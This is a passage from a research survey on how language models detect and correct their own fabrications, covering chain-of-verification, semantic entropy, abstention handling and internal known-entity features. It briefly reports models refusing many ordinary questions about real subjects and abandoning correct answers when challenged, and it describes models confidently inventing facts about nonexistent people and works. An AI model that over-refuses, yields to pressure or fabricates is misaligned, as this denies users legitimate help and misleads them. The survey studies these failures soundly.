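The effect also appears in longer texts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the model with 8 billion parameters. The paper's title overstates the case against large models, because the share of supported claims still rose with model size, from 37% to 75% on one of the tests.

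Methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty have more trouble detecting fabrications that follow from an earlier one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy averaged 0.26 for the first fabrication in a run and 0.17 for those that followed directly. Once the false premise is in the text, its consequences are easy to predict, so the later fabrications look more certain than the first.

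### Other reasons a model stands by its claim

The wording of the question also matters. Agrawal and colleagues found that models tended to say "yes" when asked whether a reference exists. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, reversed the question so that "yes" would reject the claim. They had each model paraphrase true sentences and then change one detail to make them false, such as turning a Scottish musician into an Irish one. In a separate prompt, they asked whether each sentence contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged only 21.9% of the false sentences and about 4% of the true ones, so it answered "no" to about 87% of all the sentences. The bias was therefore towards accepting the claim, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no".

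Reasoning step by step raised detection to 58.2%. This probably overstates how well the model would detect its natural fabrications, because it was given the true facts and asked to write the falsehoods, whereas fabrications tend to arise where the fact is missing. When the researchers hid the altered detail and asked the model to fill the gap, it produced the same falsehood only 3% of the time.

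Training on human approval is another likely cause. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the training data contains few examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in post-training datasets. In the four ordinary datasets, the median answer had none.

Tsui also planted the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

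blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, and models trained to reason at length had almost none.

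These errors were mostly simple ones that the models could correct when they came from someone else. Tsui also tested errors that models had made unprompted, including factual ones. When Tsui moved these errors to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch at least that share. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or changing the speaker may not have been enough.

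Seeking approval can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), challenging a model's answer lowered its accuracy, so a model that changes its answer when challenged isn't necessarily correcting an error.

The last cause is the hardest to remove, because the check draws on the same memory as the answer. A model with no record of who wrote a book has nothing to check a wrong name against. Kadotani and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step, caught over 80% of false statements about geography and companies but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. The detection rate also rose with the Wikipedia page views of the things a sentence mentioned. The check is therefore weakest on obscure subjects, where fabrication is most likely.

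A model that checks its own claim can also repeat the error that produced it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, some their own and some from other models. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, that would mean accepting 70% to 90% of its own.

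### Detecting an error and correcting it

Many systems ask the model to correct its answer as well as judge it. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this without outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics and on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

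| Model | Mathematics, first answer | After two reviews | Common sense, first answer | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, but the other models answered only 200 questions from each. GPT-4 Turbo's losses therefore amount to three questions on one set and two on another, which could be chance. The losses for Llama 2, and for GPT-3.5 on common sense, are far too large to be chance. When GPT-3.5 changed a mathematical answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and that prompting them to look for problems can steer them away from a good answer.

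Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right. With this method, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on mathematics and 89.7% on common sense. But the model got extra guesses only on questions it had answered wrong, so its score would rise even if its reviews were useless.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and correction separately on 500 harder school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 labeled 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect but fixed only 27% when asked to correct them. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% but fixed 29%, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer whether or not the model has detected a mistake. DeepSeek's chat model detected 57% and fixed 17%, but it made only 30 errors, so its percentages are rough.

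Li tested only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100% on detection, so GPT-3.5's 82% could partly reflect a tendency to do so. For the same reason, the correction figures can't show whether the model would also change right answers to wrong ones, which was the main problem in Huang and colleagues' results.

When an entity doesn't exist, detecting a fabricated detail matters more than correcting it. An invented book has no true author, so a model that changes the author's name only replaces one fabrication with another. If the claim fails the check, the model should withdraw it.

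### When a self-check carries information

The best evidence for self-checks is that they improve with model size. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers in general, and the gap widened as the models grew, which means checking improved faster than answering. Nikitin and colleagues found that P(True) beat semantic entropy on most question sets with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is consistent with this trend.

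Phalod's results suggest that a model's size alone doesn't predict how well it can check its own answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 0.555 for the average likelihood of the answer's tokens. The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where the scores were 0.667 and 0.593. For a DeepSeek model of similar size, trained to reason, P(True) did worse than average likelihood on both sets. TinyLlama, the smallest model, scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it usually gave wrong answers a higher P(True) than right ones. A self-check seems to help when the model has the relevant knowledge but used it badly the first time, and to fail when what the model has learned is false.

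A model can also agree with its own earlier answers when they are wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed in a separate set of cases. This is an association across only ten models and doesn't show that one causes the other.

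A model's rejection of a claim tends to be more informative than its confirmation. In Kadotani and colleagues' test, half of the sentences were false. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged them without reasoning first, 85% of the sentences it flagged were false, but only about 55% of those it accepted were true, barely above the 50% base rate. With step-by-step reasoning, about 68% of the sentences it accepted were true.

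This asymmetry depends on the model. Dahl and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 denied the existence of whichever court case it was asked about, which would make its denials weak evidence. Finding out how a particular model behaves requires asking it about both items known to be real and items known to be invented. Training can also change the behaviour. *Do I Really Know?* trained models to write out a check of their own factual answers, which reduced wrong answers while largely preserving the number of questions they answered.

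## Chain-of-verification: testing a draft with separate questions

When a model judges its own answer, that answer is usually in the prompt, and one verdict has to cover every claim in it. Chain-of-verification (CoVe) avoids both problems by turning the answer into short factual questions, which the model can answer in a fresh session. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024) developed the method at Meta and described it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They used no search engine or other outside source, so it is a form of self-verification. CoVe also produces a revised answer, whereas SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy produce only a score.

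### Four steps

The same model carries out every step. In the paper's main example, ChatGPT answers badly when asked to name politicians born in New York City.

1. The model drafts an answer as usual. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. Given the request and the draft, the model writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
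3. The model answers the questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens (part of New York City) for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. Given the draft, the questions and the answers, the model writes a revised answer. The new list begins with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Clinton and Bloomberg no longer appear at the top.

Clinton was a senator for New York and Bloomberg was the city's mayor, which probably explains why the model listed them as born there. Asking where one person was born leaves less room for that association. Resampling the original request might well miss the error, because a model that links Clinton with New York could list her every time.

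### Hiding the draft

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four ways of answering the questions. They differ in what the prompt contains.

| Version | How the model answers the questions | Draft in the prompt? | Other answers in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | One prompt produces the questions and the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Two-step | One prompt produces the questions, another answers them all | No | Yes |
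| Factored | Each question has its own prompt | No | No |
| Factor-and-revise | As in factored, then a further prompt compares each answer with the draft | Only for the comparison | No |

Hiding the draft guards against snowballing. If the model can see a draft that lists Clinton among politicians born in New York, it is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. The joint version leaves the draft visible, so the model can copy its mistake. The two-step version hides the draft, but a wrong answer to one question can still influence the next. The factored version prevents this by answering each question separately.

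The draft still has some influence on the answers, because the model sees it when writing the questions. A question such as "When did Clinton leave her native New York?" would carry the birthplace error into the new session. Hiding the draft also doesn't give the model new knowledge, so a model that has learned the wrong birthplace will probably repeat it.

Factor-and-revise can remove correct statements along with the ones it flags. In the paper's example, a draft about the Mexican–American War mentions Texas's "de facto secession in the 1835 Texas Revolution". Asked separately when Texas seceded, the model answers 1836, and the comparison step flags a conflict. The revised text drops the clause, including the correct statement that Mexico still considered Texas its territory. The draft's date was also defensible, since the revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence in 1836.

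### Results on Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. Its scores are now outdated, but the comparison between versions of the method is still useful.

The first test had 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city, with reference answers from the public database Wikidata. The second had 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam. Precision is the share of listed entries that are correct.

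| Version | Wikidata precision | Right entries per list | Wrong entries per list | Wikipedia precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong entries and 36% of the right ones. That loss of right entries is substantial, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. Across all 56 lists, the drafts contained about 33 right and 165 wrong entries, and the revised lists contained about 21 right and 38 wrong. The two-step and factored versions differ by only about six wrong entries in total, so the gap between them could be chance. Both clearly beat the joint version.

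The Wikipedia results are less certain. For the two-step version, the paper reports 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong entries per list. Those counts imply a precision of 0.49, which doesn't match the precision the paper reports, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

The model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly, although only about 17% of the names it had listed were right. A model can wrongly list Clinton and still answer correctly when asked where she was born. The gap shows that the model could often produce the facts needed to reject a name.

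On 418 questions with several-part answers, such as who invented the first printing press and when, CoVe also added right answers. The model answered from memory, with no accompanying text. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of the correct answers that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.48.

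Biographies were scored with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and reports the percentage that an automatic fact-checker finds support for. Multiplying this score by the number of facts gives a rough count of supported facts.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
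| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 |

Factor-and-revise roughly halved the number of unsupported facts, from 7.3 to 3.5, and kept nearly all the supported ones. Separate comparison prompts accounted for about half of the total gain in score.

When GPT-3 wrote the biographies, CoVe raised the FActScore from 45.3 to 68.6 and left 9.0 facts per biography. The two best variants of SelfCheckGPT reached about 61 and left about six facts. A stricter threshold raised one variant's score to 76.5 but left only three facts, so a high FActScore can come from deleting most of the text.

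FActScore has other weaknesses. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that scoring claim by claim counts repeated and irrelevant claims as supported. When its checks used Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that write long answers. CoVe shortens biographies, which could explain some of its gain, but when Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2's much longer biographies to ten sentences, the score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7.

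CoVe helped with both rare and common facts. For very rare facts, however, Perplexity, a commercial system that searches the web, still did better.

### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" includes the draft's answer, unlike an open question about where she was born. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes-or-no questions that the model wrote, and 0.16 with a fixed yes-or-no template. In the joint version, precision was 0.15 with both open and yes-or-no questions, perhaps because the prompt already contains the draft's answer.

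The difference between 0.22 and 0.19 is small, and since the factored lists contained only about 110 entries, three of them could account for it. But it fits with models tending to accept whatever they are asked to confirm, which Dhuliawala and colleagues also saw in ChatGPT.

### A biography of someone who doesn't exist

None of these tests included a nonexistent subject. An open question about a person's birthplace avoids suggesting a city, but it still assumes that the person exists. If she doesn't, the model can name a different city from the draft, name the same one by chance or because it tends to give that answer, or decline to answer.

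Suppose a user asks for a biography of Eleanor Whitcombe, the imaginary author of *The Beekeeper's Almanac of Lost Harbours*. The draft and answers below are also made up.

| Claim in the draft | Question in a separate session | Answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Whitby. | Where was Eleanor Whitcombe born? | Bath. | Conflict |
| She was born in 1947. | When was Eleanor Whitcombe born? | 1951. | Conflict |
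| She studied at Durham. | Where did Eleanor Whitcombe study? | I have no details of her education. | Nothing to compare |
| She is an English novelist. | What is Eleanor Whitcombe's profession? | She is an English novelist. | Match |
| Her *Almanac* came out in 1998. | When did Eleanor Whitcombe publish *The Beekeeper's Almanac of Lost Harbours*? | 1998. | Match |

The model would then remove the birthplace and the year of birth, and perhaps the university. The revised biography might read, "Eleanor Whitcombe is an English novelist who published *The Beekeeper's Almanac of Lost Harbours* in 1998." This version contains fewer fabrications than the draft, but every claim in it is still false, and the reader has fewer details to check.

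The method fails here because it treats each conflict as a separate mistake. Counting them would be more informative, since conflicts on three of five basic facts suggest the model knows very little about the person. However, an obscure but real novelist could produce the same pattern.

The question "Is there a novelist called Eleanor Whitcombe?" tests the assumption directly. If the model replies that it has no record of her, that is a reason to withdraw the whole biography in the revision step. Asking this question first would also make the others unnecessary in that case. The revision prompt must allow a complete withdrawal, or the model may only shorten the text again.

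Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench results show how much such a question could add. The table gives the percentage of invented events, places and creative works on which each model hallucinated. Jung and Gonen asked each model the questions directly, much as the factored version does.

| Model | Does it exist? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 15.2 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
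| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Asking whether an entity exists would add a great deal for GPT-OSS 20B but little for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B did better on questions about dates and places. The test set did not include people, so the rates for biographies may differ.

A model may also decline to give a date while still implying that the event took place, which Jung and Gonen count as abstaining. They read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false or invented information about related things. If the revision prompt includes such an answer, a new fabrication can enter the text.

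The extra check can make answers about real things worse. In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most on invented items also tended to abstain more on real ones. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking of a question's assumptions makes models worse at answering ordinary questions. The paper's prompts have the model turn the question into a statement, list its explicit and hidden assumptions, and check whether any is false. The same procedure could generate the existence question automatically.

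### Later tests that rely on the model alone

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested CoVe on newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using about 100 questions from each of seven sets. Averaged over the models, accuracy on HotpotQA, the set closest to factual recall, rose from 80.8% to 83.0%. Asking the models only to reason step by step gave 83.3%. On common-sense questions, CoVe lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 78.5%.

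The gains were larger on mathematics and science, including a rise from 18.6% to 37.4% on graduate-level science questions. That starting score is unusually low for such models, so the size of the gain may partly reflect how the questions were set. Tie and colleagues also found that self-correction methods generally added little to models already trained to reason.

*Do I Really Know?* builds a similar check into the model through training. For each training example, the model answers a trivia question, a stronger model writes a verification question, and the original model answers the verification question without its first answer in the prompt. The original model then answers the trivia question again, this time with the verification question and answer in the prompt. A judge compares the first and last answers, and the example ends in an answer if they agree and an abstention if they don't.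 The training skips the wrong answers in the examples so that the model doesn't learn them.

The results depended on the model. On trivia questions, Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 10.0% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 10.1%, but its right answers fell about as much, from 79.9% to 75.0%. The trained model writes the whole check in one pass, with its first answer in view, as in joint CoVe. For nonexistent entities, though, *Do I Really Know?* has an advantage over the original method because its procedure can end in an abstention.

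Two studies of models that also process images suggest that extra checks need care. *When to Rethink* (2026) had models write and answer one, two or three verification questions before judging an answer. More questions didn't reliably improve the judgement, and the paper's explanation is that errors in the intermediate answers can carry over. *SVSR* (2026) found that models checking an answer by solving the problem again leaned heavily towards confirming it. Trying to prove the answer wrong gave more balanced verdicts but was less accurate overall. *R-CoV* (2026) adapts CoVe to check for objects that a model invents when describing an image. It extracts the objects from the description and checks them against regions of the image.

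### Versions with documents or search

If the model can search for outside evidence during verification, the second answer no longer has to come from its memory. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) ran factor-and-revise on Llama 3.1 with and without search during the verification step. For the 70-billion-parameter model, search raised the factuality score on all four sets of long-answer questions, but by only 0.5 to 3.6 points. An automated comparison rated the revised answers more helpful than the same model's plain answers only 31% to 39% of the time without search, and 23% to 32% with it.

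Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, measured how much revision can damage a draft. They gave three open models financial documents to work from and listed the facts that a complete answer to each question needed. On average, factored CoVe recovered 11.7% of the facts that the draft had missed or got wrong, and damaged 4.8% of those it had right. Checking and revising in a single pass recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%.

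If f is the recovery rate, d the damage rate and m the share of facts missing or wrong in the draft, revision breaks even when

m = d / (f + d)

With the average rates for CoVe, the break-even error rate is 0.048 / (0.117 + 0.048), or about 29%. If a draft has 20 of 100 required facts wrong, revision would fix about 2.3 and damage about 3.8. If it has 50 wrong, revision would fix about 5.9 and damage about 2.4. CoVe therefore improves weak drafts but may make good ones worse. Guo and colleagues reduced the damage to 2.1% by first estimating whether a draft needed revision, then limiting what the model could change.

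They also describe checks that test the wrong thing. In one example, a draft swaps two figures from a table, and the verifier confirms that both figures appear in the document without checking what each refers to. A check on a fabricated reference could similarly confirm that the title and the author both exist, even though the author never wrote the work.

Hiding the draft still matters when documents are available. *MARCH* (2026) trains a system in which one agent answers from source documents, another splits the answer into claims, and a third answers questions about those claims from the documents alone. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a team of search agents that also keeps the checker's context separate, but notes that this isn't enough. A checker that solves the whole problem again can introduce a new chain of errors, so the system gives the checker narrow tasks, such as checking one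 name or date, or looking for a counterexample.

A checker that can search may still be biased if it knows the expected answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that a prior opinion can affect what a judge looks for and how it interprets what it finds, especially when the evidence is scattered. For example, a judge checking claims about an invented person could search for a birthplace and accept a page about someone with a similar name.

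A search that returns nothing is also evidence that the subject doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained on invented items, probably for this reason. They caution that searches for real but rare terms may return a few matches and still lead to fabrication. They also note that some users can't allow searches because of privacy or safety rules.

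## How well the methods detect that an entity does not exist

A model asked about a book that doesn't exist should abstain. Most consistency methods assume that every sample contains an answer, so their scores for invented names depend heavily on how they treat abstentions. Few studies have run these methods on names known to be fictitious.

### Ten answers about an invented name

Suppose a model is asked ten times who wrote *The Beekeeper's Almanac of Lost Harbours*. It may abstain every time, name ten different authors, name the same author every time, or mix these responses. A program that computes discrete semantic entropy can put all the abstentions in one cluster, give each its own cluster so that it counts as disagreement, or drop them and score only the remaining answers. The table gives the entropy in each case.

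| Ten answers | Abstentions share a cluster | Abstentions count as disagreement | Abstentions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 abstentions | 0 | 2.30 | No score |
| 10 different authors | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| The same author 10 times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 abstentions, 4 different authors | 1.23 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| 6 abstentions, the same author 4 times | 0.67 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 9 abstentions, 1 author | 0.33 | 2.30 | 0 |

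If all abstentions go in one cluster, a model that always abstains scores 0, the same as one that names Jane Austen ten times for *Pride and Prejudice*. If abstentions count as disagreement, a model that always abstains gets the worst possible score, even though abstaining is the best response when the entity does not exist. Farquhar and colleagues' rule for refusals in biographies has the same effect. Dropping abstentions is the riskiest choice, because nine abstentions and one invented author then look like certainty.

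The shared-cluster score mixes two quantities. If a is the share of abstentions and H is the entropy of the remaining answers, then

SE = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + (1 − a) × H

Reporting the abstention rate a and the entropy H separately distinguishes repeated abstentions from repeated identical answers. Ten abstentions give a = 1, while ten answers of "Austen" give a = 0 and H = 0. But ten identical fabricated answers also give a = 0 and H = 0, so no way of handling abstentions can detect them.

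SelfCheckGPT handles abstentions better because it starts from one main answer. If that answer names Eleanor Whitcombe and nine of ten samples abstain, the yes-or-no prompt should give the claim a score of at least 0.9. If the main answer is an abstention, samples that also abstain support it, and the score is close to 0. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, uses a variant that draws ten new answers only if the answer at temperature 0 expresses no uncertainty. This requires fewer samples, but it would miss a model that abstains at temperature 0 and invents an author in half of its other answers.

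A program also has to recognise when a model abstains, and searching for typical phrases is unreliable. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, first searched 2,520 answers for six such phrases. The only match was a song title, and the search missed both real refusals that a language model later found.

Abstentions can also differ in meaning, and Jung and Gonen sorted them into five types: an admission of ignorance, a suggestion that the name is a typo, a request for context, a guess based on the parts of the name, and a refusal to give a detail, worded as if the thing exists. Ordinary clustering would separate "There is no such book" from "I don't know when the book came out" because neither entails the other. Only the first means that the book doesn't exist, so a detector of nonexistence should label the type of abstention before it computes a score.

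### How often models accept an invented name

How often these patterns occur depends on how readily a model accepts a name it has never seen. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested this with two sets of nonexistent names. For the first, they mixed words from the names of real species and medicines and checked the 8,000 results against databases. For the second, they had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models often recognised their own inventions as fictitious, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers then searched the web to check that the names didn't exist.

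Thirteen models were asked to describe things that do not exist, and a judge model decided whether each answer treated the thing as real. The judge agreed with people about 95% of the time. The table gives the percentage of invented names that each of six models treated as real. The last column gives the percentage of short questions about real subjects, drawn from Wikipedia, that each model refused to answer.

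| Model | Invented species and medicines accepted | Invented businesses, events and products accepted | Questions about real subjects refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 7.8 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. A low acceptance rate can also be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B rarely accepted an invented name, but it also refused 83% of the questions about real subjects (last column), so it may have been declining most questions.

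All 13 models also accepted more of the mixed names than of the invented businesses, events and products. Claude models often accepted an invented species but hedged. One described the nonexistent *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. If every sample hedged in this way, a consistency check would find little disagreement.

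*HalluLens* measures how often a model accepts nonexistent names, but not how consistently it accepts the same name across samples. GPT-4o's rate of 65.9% could mean that it accepts each name in about two thirds of samples, or that it always accepts two thirds of the names and always rejects the rest. If it accepts each name only some of the time, resampling should produce a mix of invented details and abstentions. If it always accepts certain names, resampling helps only if the invented details differ between samples.

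Larger models don't always abstain more. When Jung and Gonen asked Qwen 3 models for the dates of invented events, places and creative works, the model with 1.7 billion parameters made something up 32% of the time. The rate was 10% for the model with 14 billion parameters and 33% for the one with 32 billion.

### Explaining a name and guessing it back

Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, tested a method called Self-Familiarity, which checks a name before the model answers the user's question. It has four steps:

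1. A language model extracts the names and specialist concepts from the question.
2. The model under test explains each concept in a short paragraph at temperature 0, and a program masks the concept's own words in the explanation.
3. The model reads the masked explanation and has to say what it is related to. A search through its possible replies finds the most probable one that contains the original concept, and that probability is the familiarity score.
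4. If the question contains several concepts, the method averages their scores, giving rarer concepts more weight. If the result is below a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

A model trained on text about *Pride and Prejudice* can explain the plot and easily recover the title from that explanation. For the invented *Almanac*, it might write about a widow who maps abandoned ports. Nothing in its training links that plot to the title, so the probability of producing the title should be very low. The method needs only one explanation for each concept, so it doesn't depend on whether several made-up explanations match. However, an invented name that describes its subject, such as the title of a made-up survey of network security, might be easy to guess from the explanation.

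Luo and colleagues tested the method on 180 concepts from fields such as medicine, law and music, of which 106 were real and 74 fictional. They compared it with two other methods. One draws ten explanations of a concept and measures their similarity with BERTScore, and the other asks the model whether it is familiar with the concept. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar concepts.

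| Model | Self-Familiarity | Similarity of ten explanations | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0.966 | 0.920 | 0.902 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.968 | 0.863 | 0.564 |
| MPT 7B | 0.935 | 0.802 | 0.568 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.905 | 0.876 | 0.783 |

Comparing ten explanations worked fairly well on all four models, while the direct question was close to guessing on two of them. When the researchers put the concepts into ordinary questions, the similarity score fell to between 0.65 and 0.87, while Self-Familiarity stayed above 0.91. A third of the generated questions were yes-or-no, and their short answers can agree by chance, which may explain some of the drop.

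The test doesn't measure how well either method detects nonexistence, because the "unfamiliar" group also contains real concepts. The researchers had GPT-4 rate how well each model could explain the real concepts and labelled those with low ratings unfamiliar. The reported accuracy figures imply that 20 of the 106 real concepts were unfamiliar to Vicuna and 37 to MPT. In the main example, Vicuna gets a low score for Beyfortus, a real drug newly approved at the time. The method correctly prevents a false description of the drug, but a user would be wrong to take the low score as proof that Beyfortus didn't exist.

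Self-Familiarity also requires control over how the model generates text, so it can't run on systems that return only finished answers. Luo and colleagues tested only four small models, all from 2023.

### Semantic entropy on invented athletes

Most tests of resampling on obscure subjects, including those on biographies, use real people, so they can't show whether a detector can tell an unknown person from a nonexistent one.

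*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out another drawback of obscure real names, which is that researchers can't establish whether a model's training data included them. The paper instead generates artificial names of cities, drugs and diseases from the letter patterns of real ones, then removes any that match a database entry or turn up in a web search. Even this filtering can't guarantee that a name is absent from the training data.

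In the most direct comparison, Brzezinka tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones with plausible Polish names. Each model answered "Who is this?" in one sentence, five times for each name. Another language model then clustered the answers by meaning. With five answers, the highest possible entropy across clusters is ln 5 = 1.61.

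| Model size (parameters) | Famous, mean entropy | Obscure, mean entropy | Invented, mean entropy | AUROC, famous against invented | AUROC, famous against obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.91 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.59 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 7 billion | 0.67 | 1.47 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 11 billion | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy separated famous athletes from invented ones moderately well. With only 42 names in each group, each AUROC in that column is uncertain by about 0.1, so the differences between models could be due to chance. More importantly, obscure real athletes had a higher average entropy than invented ones at every model size. A detector that treated high entropy as a sign of nonexistence would therefore tend to rank obscure real athletes as more suspect than invented ones.

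The answers about invented athletes also agreed more than one might expect. The largest model's average entropy was 0.97, close to the 0.95 that results when three of five answers match and the other two differ from them and from each other. One possible reason is that "Who is this?" has easily guessed answers, such as "a Polish footballer". Another is that some invented names resemble famous ones, as "Roman Lewandowicz" resembles the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Brzezinka didn't test either explanation. A question about a specific detail, such as the athlete's first club, might produce more varied answers.

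Abstentions had almost no effect on these results. In 2,520 answers about athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. The test is therefore informative only about models that nearly always answer, and it covers only one family of fairly small models.

### Recognition inside the model

Models often have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, even when their answers don't show it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many simpler components called features. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

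Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. For example, the known-entity feature was active for "Michael Jordan", while the unknown-entity feature was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features to test whether they affected the answers. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. When they strengthened the known-entity feature during a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, the model invented an answer instead of refusing. The features also affect how much the model draws on the name when it retrieves facts, so they seem to be part of how it recalls facts.

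Even so, the model was biased towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity. This helps explain why direct questions do badly on invented names. The internal signal only weakly affects how the model describes its own knowledge.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar entities suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

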